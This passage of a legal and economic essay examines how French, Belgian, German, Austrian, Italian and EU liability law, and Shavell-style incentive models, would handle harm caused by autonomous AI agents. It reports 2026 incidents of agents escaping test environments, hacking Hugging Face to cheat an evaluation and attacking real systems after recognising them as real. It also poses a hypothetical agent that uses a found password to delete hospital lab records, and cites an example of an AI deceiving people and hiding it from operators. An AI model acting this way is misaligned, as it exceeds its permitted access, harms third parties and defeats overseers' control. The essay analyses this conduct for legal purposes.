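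The dispute returned to the European Parliament in October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, said the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act, which sets safety duties for AI systems. Henna Virkkunen, who heads technology policy at the Commission, also considers that Act sufficient for autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

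The AI Act allows the Commission to question and fine developers, which may prevent some harm but does not compensate victims. The package Kokalari steered through Parliament also weakens her argument, because it cut back the Act and delayed a core part of it.

The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. Her comparison supports strict liability, which the 2024 directive already imposes on the maker of a defective AI system that injures someone. The withdrawn proposal required fault, so it would not have treated AI firms like charger makers. Van Sparrentak goes further and wants a new act that also covers testing and development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

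### What the statutes leave to national courts

Without the proposed directive, victims must rely on national liability rules, including the old codes, for many kinds of AI harm.

| Harm | Why the 2024 directive does not cover it |
|---|---|
| A company's losses, for instance after an agent breaks into its systems | Only natural persons can claim |
| A self-employed person's work equipment or work data | It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work |
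| Purely financial loss, such as a bad purchase by an agent | Not a listed type of damage |
| Damage to reputation, invasion of privacy, discrimination | Not listed either, though other laws may apply |
| Injury by a system as safe as the public may expect | There is no defect |
| Injury through a deployer's careless use of a sound system | The deployer is not liable as such |
| Harm by a system that its developer has neither sold nor put into service | The developer has a defence |

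Hugging Face is a company, so it could not claim under the directive even if a defect had caused the break-in. If the agents were still being tested, OpenAI could also argue that it had not yet put them into service. The directive defines putting into service as a product's first commercial use in the EU, and it is uncertain whether an internal test counts.

National law fills these gaps unevenly, since a purely financial loss is much easier to recover in France than in Germany.

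### What judges may no longer do

Judges can no longer develop strict liability for defective products as freely as French judges developed liability for things. In 2002 the EU's Court of Justice held that member states may not keep a general liability regime for defective products that is stricter than the 1985 directive's. Article 3 of the new directive likewise forbids stricter or more lenient national rules, unless the directive allows them. These limits bind judges as well as parliaments, because court rulings are part of national law.

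A judge who holds an AI developer strictly liable for a defect must therefore let it argue that the defect was undiscoverable, unless national law validly excludes that defence. The judge also may not make every developer disprove a defect simply because its product is new, since the directive sets out when courts may presume a defect.

National liability rules still apply if they rest on something other than a product defect, such as fault or a warranty. The German duty to secure a source of danger therefore remains, as does the reversed burden of proof from the vaccine case. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, thinks German fault liability matters most after a product's release, because European product liability law does not deal with that period. However, European law now does cover that period for software under the manufacturer's control.

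Austrian strict liability for dangerous businesses should survive the directive too, because it depends on the danger of the activity. French liability for things should also survive when the victim sues an owner or user, since that claim does not depend on a defect. Liability based on custody of structure is more doubtful when the custodian is the manufacturer. It requires an internal defect, so in practice it makes the manufacturer strictly liable for a defective product, which is what the directive regulates.

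The boundary is also uncertain in Denmark. Reed Smith reports that Denmark wants to keep a rule under which a distributor must prove that it did not make a defective product dangerous. Denmark classifies this as fault liability, but the victim must first prove a defect, and the Court of Justice may have to decide whether the classification is enough for Denmark to keep the rule.

If the tug's boiler exploded today and the law on workplace accidents did not apply, Teffaine's widow could still hold the owners liable as custodians for a flaw that nobody could have found. If she brought a strict liability claim against Oriolle, the builder, he could argue in his defence that the flaw was undiscoverable. French judges would similarly be freer to impose strict liability for harm caused by AI on a deployer than on the developer, although the developer is usually better able to repair the system.

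## An autonomous AI agent judged under the old codes

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*). California's attorney general sued the company in November. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on the complaint, reports that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The company told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times.

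OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, a Claude model entered the real systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. A wider search found a fourth incident, from January 2026 (SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*).

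All these incidents happened during tests. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission is preparing to investigate both companies, but that the AI Act exempts research and legal experts doubt it applies. The civil codes contain no such exemption, and the engine that killed Adolphe Dufer at La Louvière in 1894 was on its first run.

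### A billing repair that goes wrong

Suppose a furniture wholesaler pays a developer for an AI agent and uses it to repair the wholesaler's billing system. The agent runs on the developer's computers. While tracing missing invoices, it comes across a password for a stranger's server, which holds laboratory results for hospitals. Nobody has asked it to go there, but it logs in and deletes thousands of records as duplicates.

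The company that owns the records spends €1 million restoring them and loses €2 million in business while its service is down. A patient starts her cancer treatment six weeks late because her results are missing, and her illness gets worse. Neither victim has a contract with the wholesaler or the developer.

Suppose also that the developer's logs show all of this. This assumption favours the victims, because the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions. A victim who doesn't know which agent entered its server cannot use any of the rules below.

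In *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Software*, a study for the Commission, Geistfeld, Karner and colleagues (2023) examine how existing law allocates harm caused by AI, a question they regard as largely unresolved. The answers for the wholesaler's agent have to come mostly from rules judges made for other machines.

### Is software a thing?

French liability for things would suit both victims, because it requires no fault and covers every kind of loss. Article 1242 refers to "things" without specifying whether they must be tangible. Judges have applied it to smoke, gas and electric current. Software is a harder case, because it consists of instructions and exists only as a copy on some machine.

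In April 2016 France's justice minister published a draft reform that limited strict liability to "tangible things" in a person's custody (translated by Dejean de La Batie, 2016, in *Proposals Reforming French Civil Liability*). The draft never became law, and both sides can use it to argue about whether the code covers software. If the code already excluded software, the drafters had no need to add "tangible". But drafters of such reforms mostly write down settled case law, so they may have thought that judges had always meant physical objects.

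The Paris lawyer Philippe Métais (2024), in *Vers une responsabilité civile « présumée » ?*, thinks that article 1242 could apply to AI. He describes a proposal to divide custody, under which the hardware maker would answer for the physical structure and the algorithm's developer for its behaviour. He adds that this does not work for AI without a physical body, and the wholesaler's agent has none. The proposal also changes the meaning of the old terms. In the cylinder cases, whoever used the thing had custody of its behaviour. An algorithm is part of a system's internal make-up, so under the old terms its developer should have custody of structure.

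The records company could avoid this difficulty by naming a computer as the thing. The agent ran on the developer's machines, which are tangible, and signals from those machines deleted the records. Since 1940 judges have not always required contact between the thing and the victim. This argument is artificial, though hardly more so than the 1896 reading of article 1384. It would be harder to make if the developer rented its computers, because the owner of a data centre does not direct the programs that its customers run there.

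The victim must also show that the thing played an active part in causing the harm. If a moving thing did not touch the victim, the victim must show that it was defective or that its position, condition or behaviour was abnormal. Métais expects this to be hard with AI because algorithms are so complex. It should be easy in the case of the wholesaler's agent, because a program for repairing one firm's invoices behaves abnormally when it deletes another firm's records, whatever happened inside the model.

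### Who has custody of an agent?

Since *Franck*, the custodian has been the person with the use, direction and control of the thing. The wholesaler certainly had the use of the agent, but it set only the goal, not the steps, and could have stopped the agent only if someone had been watching.

*Les régimes de responsabilité à l'épreuve de l'IA*, a chapter of a French handbook, calls liability for things helpful but incomplete. It warns that some liability questions would require a court to establish when, and under what constraint, an AI decided to act harmfully, and it considers this technically impossible. Custody does not depend on such a finding, however, because it concerns power over the thing and not the cause of the accident.

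The wholesaler might argue that, like Franck, it had lost control by the time the harm occurred. But a thief took Franck's car and became its custodian, whereas nobody took the agent from the wholesaler. If the argument succeeded, the agent would have no custodian unless the developer was one. The code already rejects this kind of defence for animals by making the owner or user liable for an animal that has escaped.

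The developer is a stronger candidate than the wholesaler under *Oxygène liquide*, where the question was whether the person holding the cylinder had received every means of preventing the harm. The developer could inspect the model, retrain it and learn what it had done for other customers, while the wholesaler could do none of this. An expert group that advised the Commission in 2019 made a similar distinction between a "frontend operator", who controls the use of a system and benefits from it, and a "backend operator", who continuously defines the system's features and provides data and support.

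French judges recognise a separate custody of structure only where the thing has a dangerous force of its own and an internal defect. An agent that picks its own targets has more force of its own than a bottle of cider. The defect is harder to establish, but after *Pouyanne* judges can presume that an unexplained cause lay inside the thing. If they accept that software is a thing, the rulings point to the developer as the liable party, because the wholesaler used the agent for the job it was sold to do.

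European law limits that route. The directive of 2024 rules out stricter national rules, so the patient would have to bring any strict liability claim against the developer under the directive. But in 2009 the EU's Court of Justice allowed France to keep stricter rules for damage to property used for work, in a case about a hospital generator that had caught fire. The old directive did not cover such property, and neither does the new one. Oddly, French judges would therefore have more freedom to help the records company than to help the patient.

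The patient could still sue the wholesaler as custodian if it had custody of the agent's behaviour. She would probably recover part of her loss even if her doctors could not say that earlier treatment would have helped, because French courts compensate the loss of a real chance.

### The agent's own choice as a defence

Force majeure would not excuse the developer, even though nobody told the agent to enter the server, because the event has to be external as well as unforeseeable. The agent's choices come from inside the agent, just as the bad weld in *Teffaine* lay inside the engine, so their unpredictability is no defense.

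California reaches the same result by statute. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that Section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". A nonprofit relied on that section when it sued OpenAI in September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The section removes one defence but does not create liability, so a claimant still needs another rule to sue under, such as the one Article 1242 would supply in France.

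The French reform draft could have weakened this position. It defined force majeure outside contract as an event that the defendant could not prevent "through appropriate measures", without requiring the event to be external. A developer with a good testing record could have argued that no appropriate measure would have stopped the agent.

The victim's own carelessness is a more realistic defence. In some of Anthropic's incidents, the models got in through weak passwords. If the records company had used a weak password on its server, courts in any of the countries discussed here could reduce its damages. The patient did not choose the password, so this defence should not reduce hers.

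### Belgium and the missing defect

Belgium replaced its version of the old article 1384 on 1 January 2025. Article 6.16 of its new code makes the custodian liable for a defect in a tangible thing, a restriction that France considered but has not adopted. The records company would have to rely on the developer's computers and argue that the program made them defective. Belgian judges have interpreted "defect" broadly before, as with the live cable on the ground.

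Courts may also infer a defect without identifying it, but only if the accident could not have happened without one. An agent's accident often could have happened without a defect. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because the prompts had told the models that everything within reach was part of an exercise. The developer could give a similar account of the billing repair if, for example, an old file had listed the stranger's server among the wholesaler's own. An agent without a defect might then have done the same thing, so the court could not infer one.

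In a volume edited by Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer, the Paris law professor Jean-Sébastien Borghetti doubts that a defect is a suitable basis for liability in most AI accidents. A broken weld can be compared with a sound one, but a learned program has no correct version to compare it with. Comparing it with a person is also misleading, because a system that causes fewer accidents than people do will still cause some that any person would have avoided. Another essay in the volume takes the opposite view of defects in AI.

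Gerhard Wagner, a Berlin law professor, thinks the notion of defect can survive if courts ask whether the system as a whole causes more harm than a reasonable alternative would, instead of looking at the single accident. He wants liability to rest mainly with manufacturers, because users no longer control what autonomous machines do.

Wagner's test fits the wholesaler's agent better, but it requires statistical evidence that the developer holds. To prove the defect, the records company would need to know how often this agent strays and how often competing agents do. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control became public because an attorney general had investigated. Even that figure is hard to use without knowing how many tests produced it.

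### Germany: who owns the disks?

The first step is easier for the patient in Germany, because the code protects her body and health. But she must prove that the six weeks made her illness worse, because German courts do not compensate a lost chance.

The records company first has to identify a protected interest. German appeal courts have treated deleting data as damage to the disk that stored it. If the company owned its disks, it can claim for the property damage and for the business it lost as a result. If it rented storage from a cloud provider, it has no property to rely on.

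It could then invoke the right to an established business, which judges added to the code's list of protected rights. Courts protect that right only against interference aimed at the business itself, though, and the agent's actions were aimed at invoices. Deleting other people's data is also a crime in Germany, and breaking that law can give rise to a claim under §823(2). But the crime requires intent, and no human intended the deletion. A €3 million claim may therefore depend on who owned the disks.

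The next requirement is fault. The developer created the danger, so it has a duty to guard against it. Since the summer of 2026, developers of AI agents have had more experience to draw on than the Zeppelin's owner had at Echterdingen. Anthropic listed measures that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely, including checking every path to the internet beforehand, watching the logs in real time and reviewing transcripts more thoroughly. It also thought a prompt stating clearly which systems were in scope might have been enough.

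These measures are ordinary and, as far as one can tell, not very expensive. The judges in the fowl plague case saw the ultraviolet lamp the same way. Anthropic also says that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour. A developer that sold an agent without comparable safeguards would find it hard to claim that it had been careful. A developer that had them might well win if its agent got past them in a way nobody had seen before.

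Under the fowl plague rule, once the victim had shown a defect, the developer would have to prove that it was not at fault. Business victims can rely on the rule too, since the claimant in that case ran a farm. The court's point about who holds the evidence applies more strongly to a developer that runs the system itself. But victims would still have to prove the defect, and would face the difficulties that Borghetti describes.

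The wholesaler bears no such burden under the general rule. The records company would have to prove that the wholesaler gave the agent more access than the job needed, or wrongly left it unattended. If both firms took reasonable care, neither pays. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*, a comment by the health law scholar Mindy Duffourc, identifies this as the central problem with fault rules for AI. She still expects national courts to adapt those rules, and thinks that rules built up from national experience may work better than European ones.

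Herbert Zech, another Berlin professor, draws the opposite conclusion and favours strict liability for autonomous systems. He argues that a court can apply a fault rule well only if it knows which precautions are sufficient, and nobody yet knows that for systems that learn. In his view, the loss should fall on whoever can control the risk. Where control is so scattered that no one has it, he would turn to social insurance. German judges could not adopt strict liability on their own because of the enumeration principle.

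### Austria: is an agent a dangerous business?

In Austria, the owner of a car steered by an AI system is liable for accidents under the existing statute on road and rail accidents, as the University of Graz's *Who is liable for AI failures* points out. For other uses of AI, liability is an open question, and judges would have to decide whether to extend that statute by analogy.

The ghost train case is a discouraging precedent for the victims. If the break-in came from a flaw in how the developer trained this agent, judges could again see a special circumstance rather than a general danger. The better argument is that this kind of system is dangerous even without a flaw, because any agent that can run commands and use passwords it finds can damage every computer it can reach.

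The judges also require a raised probability of harm, and the disclosures support both sides. Anthropic's six runs amount to about one in 23,500 among tests in which the models were supposed to break into something. That is a low rate for a single task, but a developer whose customers start millions of tasks a day would see many break-ins if a similar rate held in ordinary use, which nobody has shown. The result may depend on whether judges look at one task or at the whole business, and their test refers to the business.

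The remaining condition is a danger of exceptionally large harm. The OGH has held that this danger need not be to the interest for which the victim claims, which helps the victims somewhat. The records company could therefore point to the harm an agent might do inside a hospital's systems, even though the company lost only data and customers.

The court would probably refuse this extension for an agent that repairs invoices, since it has refused most others like it. An agent built to break into computers to test their security is more likely to count as dangerous. Even a successful claim might not cover the whole €3 million, because the statute applies to death, injury and damage to property. The OGH's 2015 ruling on share certificates was based on the lack of added risk, so it does not settle how judges would treat a purely financial loss from a dangerous business.

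### Italy's article on dangerous activities

Italian judges would not need an analogy, because Article 2050 of the Civil Code of 1942 covers anyone who causes harm through an activity that is dangerous by its nature or because of the means used. That person must pay damages unless they prove that they took every suitable measure to avoid the harm. This reversed burden of proof is much like the one the Spanish Supreme Court developed without a statutory text.

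Billing is not dangerous by nature, so under article 2050 the victims would have to argue that an autonomous agent is a dangerous means. Ruffolo's *«Persona elettronica» e teoria dell'illecito* discusses the article in connection with high-risk AI. Judges could refer to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, but ordinary billing is not on it. A judge who followed the list would have to find that the agent was not dangerous, even though it had delayed a cancer treatment.

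The old Italian data protection code offers better support. Until 2018 it applied article 2050 to everyone who processed personal data, whether or not their work was otherwise dangerous. An agent that can open and erase strangers' medical records poses at least as great a danger as an ordinary customer database.

If article 2050 applies, the wholesaler may be liable for using the dangerous means and the developer for supplying it. Italian courts have already applied the article to makers of medicines. Each firm can avoid liability by proving that it took every suitable measure. For the wholesaler, these might be narrow permissions, a list of systems the agent may enter and a person who approves deletions. The developer has to account for training, testing and monitoring. Unlike Teffaine's employers, it could win by showing that nobody could have discovered the flaw, although judges tend to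 find a missing measure after an accident.

The victims also have an advantage over their German counterparts. Italian law covers unjust damage in general and has no list of protected interests, so the records company would not have to prove who owned the disks.

### Treating the agent like an employee

All these rules treat the agent as an object or as part of an activity. The legal scholars Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner propose treating it like a human helper. Someone who delegates decisions to software benefits from its autonomy and, in their view, should answer for its wrongful choices as an employer answers for an employee's. The victim would not have to prove that the user was careless or the product defective. The agent would need just enough legal status for a court to find that it had breached a duty, and it would not own or pay anything. The 2019 expert group also recommended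 that a business using autonomous technology in place of human helpers be liable as it would be for the helpers.

The French rule on employers shows how this would work. The 2016 draft, which largely follows the case law, makes employers strictly liable unless the employee acted outside his functions, without authorisation and for purposes unrelated to his tasks. The agent had no authorisation and went beyond its job, but it deleted the records while looking for invoices. Its purpose was therefore related to its task, and the wholesaler would have to pay for both losses. An employer would also be liable if a human technician had used a stray password in the same way.

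A court must also decide that the agent did something for which a person would be liable. This is obvious for the technician and probably for the agent too. In four of Anthropic's runs the model recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real but continued the attack. A person who did that would clearly be at fault. Another run is harder to judge. The model had been told in its prompt that it was in a simulation, and it published malicious software after wrongly concluding that this was still true. A court might excuse a junior employee whose employer had given him the same false information, and the victims would then get nothing.

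Comparing agents with people may also become too lenient once agents are better at a task, because a failure that would be excusable in a person may be poor performance for a machine. The expert group suggested that courts should then compare the agent with other available technology, but this brings back the problem of finding a benchmark.

Some Italian writers trace the comparison back to Roman law, in which a master answered for his slaves, and Ruffolo writes of an "algorithmic slave". Cursi (2026), a professor of Roman law writing in *IA*, rejects the comparison. She argues that a slave was a person under his master's power, and that this status offers no meaningful parallel for attributing liability to artificial entities. The objection is sound as history, but it weakens Beckers and Teubner's argument less, because that argument rests on the benefits of delegation and does not need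 Roman precedent.

Wagner's point about control is more serious. An employer interviews an employee, trains him and sees him at work, while the wholesaler received an agent that the developer had trained and could change overnight. The developer may therefore resemble the employer more closely, with the wholesaler as a customer who borrowed a worker. French law looks for the person with the power to give orders, and here both the developer and the wholesaler gave them. Making the wholesaler pay also leaves a small firm with a €3 million loss that it could hardly have prevented. It could try to recover the money from the developer, but its contract may rule that out.

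The proposal would also achieve less outside France and Italy. In Germany a wholesaler that bought a well-reviewed agent and followed the instructions could use the careful employer's defence under §831. Austria's §1315 makes an employer liable to strangers only for a helper who is unfit for the work, or whom the employer knows to be dangerous. A wholesaler that had read about the break-ins of 2026 might count as knowing that its agent was dangerous, so the rule would penalise better-informed customers.

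An AI agent can also be compared to an animal. Mayrhofer's *Außervertragliche Haftung für fremde Autonomie* compares liability for human, animal and technical agents, all of which act with some autonomy. The rules for animals suit an AI agent in one respect, because liability doesn't depend on whether the animal was at fault. In France the keeper would be liable in nearly every case. In German law the keeper of a pet is strictly liable, but the keeper of a working animal can avoid liability by proving that he took care. An agent bought to repair invoices would be treated like a working animal, so the German victims would gain only a reversed burden of proof.

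### One operator

Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, accepts that general liability rules are flexible enough, in theory, to deal with new kinds of harm. He objects that because several people have a hand in an AI system and a different rule may apply to each, victims have to litigate to find out who is liable. For high-risk AI, he would replace fault and defect with strict liability for one operator, whoever controls the system and benefits economically from its use. The operator would pay the victim, then recover from others in the chain or cover the cost through insurance and prices.

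The wholesaler's agent illustrates his complaint. The same deletion leads to different defendants in different countries, and within Germany the claim may depend on who owned a disk. His remedy fits the example less well. If the law applied it only to high-risk systems, an agent sold for billing would probably fall outside it, and the victims would have to rely on the old codes. "Control" and "benefit" also describe both the wholesaler and the developer, so a statute would have to choose between them or name both, which he suggests as an alternative. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) also questions whether strict liability for every user of a high-risk system is proportionate when some users are not experts.

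| Route | Who pays | The records company's €3 million | The patient's injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| France: liability for things | The wholesaler as custodian, or the developer as custodian of structure | All of it, if software or the computer running it counts as the thing | From the wholesaler if it is custodian; the developer answers mainly under the 2024 directive |
| France: fault | Whichever firm the victim proves careless | All of it | Yes, including a lost chance of recovery |
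| Belgium: defective thing | The custodian of the computer that ran the agent | All of it, on proof of a defect | Yes, on the same proof |
| Germany: fault | The developer, unless it disproves fault once the victim has shown a defect; the wholesaler if the victim proves it careless | All of it if the company owned the disks; otherwise doubtful | Yes, if she proves that the delay made her worse |
| Austria: dangerous business by analogy | Whoever runs the dangerous business, probably the developer | Only so far as the loss follows from damaged property | Yes, but judges would probably refuse the analogy |
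| Italy: article 2050 | Either firm, unless it proves that it took every suitable measure | All of it, if the agent is a dangerous means | Yes, on the same condition |
| Agent as employee, France | The wholesaler | All of it | Yes |
| Agent as employee, Germany | The wholesaler, unless it chose and supervised the agent carefully | All of it if the company owned the disks; otherwise doubtful | Yes, if she proves that the delay made her worse |
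| Directive of 2024 | The developer, if the agent was defective | Nothing | Yes |

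## How judge-made and statutory liability change a developer's incentives

The records company and the patient would sue to recover their losses. The prospect of such claims may also lead the next developer to take more care. Economists have a standard model for predicting when it will and where judge-made rules and statutes have different effects.

### What a precaution saves the firm

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, the economist Steven Shavell (1980) judged liability rules by the benefits people get from an activity, minus accident losses and the cost of preventing accidents. By that measure, a firm should take a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. A firm that considers only its own finances will take the precaution if it costs less than the damages the firm expects to avoid paying. Liability gives the right incentive when the precaution reduces the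 firm's expected damages by as much as it reduces expected harm.

Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance each year of causing €100 million of harm, so the expected harm is €1 million a year. A precaution costing €0.4 million a year halves that chance. It prevents €0.5 million of expected harm a year, so the firm should take it, but whether it does depends on the liability rule.

| Rule | Expected damages without the precaution | With it | Saving | Does the firm pay €0.4m for it? |
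|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, full damages | €1.0m | €0.5m | €0.5m | Yes |
| Strict liability, damages capped at €50m | €0.5m | €0.25m | €0.25m | No |
| Strict liability, victims recover in 60% of cases | €0.6m | €0.3m | €0.3m | No |
| Fault liability, same 60%, careless firm pays for every accident | €0.6m | €0 | €0.6m | Yes |
| Fault liability, same 60%, careless firm pays only for accidents the precaution would have prevented | €0.3m | €0 | €0.3m | No |

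Victims often recover nothing because they can't tell whose system harmed them or can't afford to sue. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) notes that people turn to AI legal advice because they lack a lawyer, and they would need one to sue the provider.

Fault liability can make up for claims that victims never bring, because a careful firm pays nothing, whereas under strict liability it still pays for the accidents that remain. But the court must be able to tell when a firm has skipped the precaution. If judges noticed this in only half of the cases that victims brought, the firm's saving from taking the precaution would fall from €0.6 million to €0.3 million, and it would not take it. Judges would have to notice in at least two thirds of those cases for the firm to take the precaution.

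The last row of the table reflects an objection that Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan raise in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*. A careless firm can argue that the accident would have happened anyway, and in this example that is true of half the accidents. If the firm pays only for the other half, fault liability gives it no more reason to be careful than strict liability does.

With AI, often nobody will know which accidents the precaution would have stopped. A French judge might award half the loss as a lost chance, which produces the €0.3 million in the last row. A German judge who required proof of causation would dismiss every claim, and the firm would save nothing by being careful. If the judge presumed causation and the firm could not disprove it, the careless firm would pay for every accident and the precaution would be worth its cost. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive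 contained a presumption of this kind, a procedural rule that could have decided whether some firms took precautions.

### How much to use the system

A firm also chooses how many agents to run and for what tasks. Shavell's main argument for strict liability is about this choice, which he calls the level of activity. In his example, if taxi drivers pay only when they are careless, careful drivers' fares don't cover the cost of the injuries they still cause, so passengers take too many taxis and more pedestrians are hurt. Strict liability raises fares and reduces the number of rides.

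Suppose the AI system in the example earns €0.7 million a year before safety costs and damages. Under fault liability, the firm keeps €0.3 million after paying for the precaution, so it continues to run the system. But the system still causes €0.5 million of expected harm a year, a net loss to society of €0.2 million. Under full strict liability, the firm would bear that loss and would have to raise its prices, find a safer design or close the service.

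This result assumes that the firm's income reflects the service's full value. If many people benefit without paying, as with a free chatbot, strict liability could lead the firm to close a service worth keeping. The Chinese judges who chose fault liability had a similar concern.

The level of activity matters less when the victims are customers who understand the risk, because they will weigh it when deciding whether to buy. The records company and the patient had no connection to the agent that harmed them, so under fault liability the wholesaler would buy the agent at a price that did not reflect the danger to them.

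Strict liability can also make victims less careful about their own activity. A company that expects full compensation has less reason to limit the data it keeps on internet-connected servers. Shavell proved that no liability rule that depends on care and harm gives both sides the right incentive, because each side would have to bear the whole loss to have it. Strict liability is better where restraining the person who causes the harm matters more. That is clearly true in the patient's case, since the patient could have done nothing useful about someone else's agent.

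### Harm larger than the firm's assets

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) explains that an injurer with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Large firms can behave the same way, and Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

Let *x* be what a firm spends on care each year, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm. The best level of care minimises *x + p(x)h*. A firm whose assets *t* are smaller than *h* minimises *x + p(x)t* instead, just as it would if a statute capped its liability at *t*. In the example above, a strictly liable firm takes the precaution only if it has at least €80 million to lose.

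Under fault liability €40 million is enough, because the precaution removes the firm's whole liability. Shavell concluded that fault rules suffer less from the problem. But Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's objection applies here too. If the careless firm pays only for accidents it could have prevented, the threshold returns to €80 million.

Limited assets weaken a firm's incentive to reduce the size of an accident even more than its incentive to prevent one. Suppose an emergency switch would limit the harm from €100 million to €60 million. The switch prevents €0.4 million of expected harm a year, but a firm with €50 million loses everything either way and gains nothing by installing it. In an essay for Noema, the American law professor Gabriel Weil makes the same point about an AI system that kills a million people. Once the damages would bankrupt the company, it has no financial reason to limit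 any further harm.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) proposes making firms pay for such risks after smaller accidents that reveal them. In its example, an AI system deceives people into joining a drug trial and hides this from its operators. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

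Weil concedes that estimating the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen is very difficult, but he rightly adds that regulators face the same problem earlier and with less information. His proposal also fails if no small accidents come before the catastrophe. The more basic obstacle in most civil law countries is that courts may only compensate the victim for her loss, so the firm would pay $10 million, about half a percent of the expected harm. American state courts could adopt Weil's idea themselves, but in continental Europe it would almost certainly need a statute.

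### Insurance

A firm that cannot pay in full for the harm it might cause has little reason to insure. If a firm with $30,000 in assets buys $100,000 of insurance, 70% of the premium covers losses it would never have had to pay. Legislatures often respond by making insurance compulsory, as France did for motorists in 1958.

Whether compulsory insurance makes firms safer depends on which precautions the insurer can observe. In Shavell's model, a fully insured firm takes the right amount of care if its premium depends on its precautions. If the insurer can't observe them, the firm takes no care, because it pays the same premium whatever it does. Shavell gives the example of a utility whose insurer could easily check whether the utility had installed a safety device, but not how well it trained its operators.

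An insurer of AI agents could probably check which systems an agent can enter, whether a person approves deletions and whether the developer keeps logs. It would find it much harder to judge how well the developer had trained the model. Compulsory insurance might therefore improve the controls around an agent while weakening the developer's incentive to improve the agent itself.

The law can instead require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets, which keeps their own money at risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that this may exclude firms that ought to operate. His earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage but whose expected losses are only $100,000. Its owner might be willing to pay that sum without having millions in the bank, and small AI developers would be in the same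 position.

Judges cannot set up either scheme by deciding a lawsuit, but they can make a richer party pay, which Shavell also recommends if that party can control the injurer. French judges did this when they held the owner of an exploding cylinder liable instead of the carrier. A developer of AI agents, however, may be too small to pay for the harm.

The Dutch civil code shows how a general rule can discourage insurance. Article 6:109, translated in Werro and Palmer's *The Boundaries of Strict Liability in European Tort Law* (2004), lets a court reduce damages if the full amount would be clearly unacceptable, taking account of the parties' finances. The court may not reduce them below the amount for which the defendant was insured or was required to be insured. A small firm without cover could therefore pay less than an identical firm that bought some. A statute that made insurance compulsory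 would remove that advantage.

### Standards that nobody knows in advance

The analysis so far has assumed that the firm knows what a court would demand. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, Calfee and Craswell (1985) examined what happens when the firm has to guess, using a railway's sparks as their example. Spending more on spark arresters lowers both the chance that a court will find the railway at fault and the damages the railway would then owe.

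Suppose the AI developer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a court would find it careless without the €0.4 million precaution, and a 10 percent chance with it. If every victim sues, the precaution cuts its expected damages from €0.7 million to €0.05 million. That saves the developer €0.65 million but prevents only €0.5 million of harm, so the developer would take the precaution even if it cost €0.6 million. It might also buy an audit that makes nobody safer but makes a court less likely to find it careless.

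Now suppose judges can barely distinguish careful developers from careless ones, and a careless developer has a 40 percent chance of being held liable while a careful one has a 30 percent chance. The precaution then reduces expected damages only from €0.4 million to €0.15 million, so the developer skips it.

Calfee and Craswell express this balance in a formula. Let *x* be the level of risk a firm chooses, *L(x)* the expected harm, and *F(x)* the probability that a court finds that level too high. At the best level of risk, *x\**, the firm has a reason to be even more careful if *F′(x\*)L(x\*)* is greater than *[1 − F(x\*)]L′(x\*)*. The left side is the firm's gain from lowering its chance of being found liable, and the right side is the part of any extra harm that it doesn't expect to pay for. If a careless firm pays only for the harm its carelessness added, the left side becomes zero and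 uncertainty can only make firms less careful.

The unweighted list of factors in the Chinese Opinions leaves developers with this kind of uncertainty. Under strict liability, courts don't have to decide whether a developer took enough care, but they may face other questions, such as whether software is a thing or who has custody of it. A firm that sees only a 50 percent chance that strict liability applies will expect victims to recover only half the time, and will take too little care.

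A court could reduce the uncertainty by relying on industry standards. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI safety standards already carry legal weight in the United States, because courts there judge negligence by reasonable practice. It also argues that better documentation of risk management would make AI safer and cut developers' costs. But standards give firms little reason to do more than the standard requires, and firms often help write them. The German judges in the fowl plague case avoided this problem by refusing to treat the industry's usual practice as enough.

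### Before the first judgment

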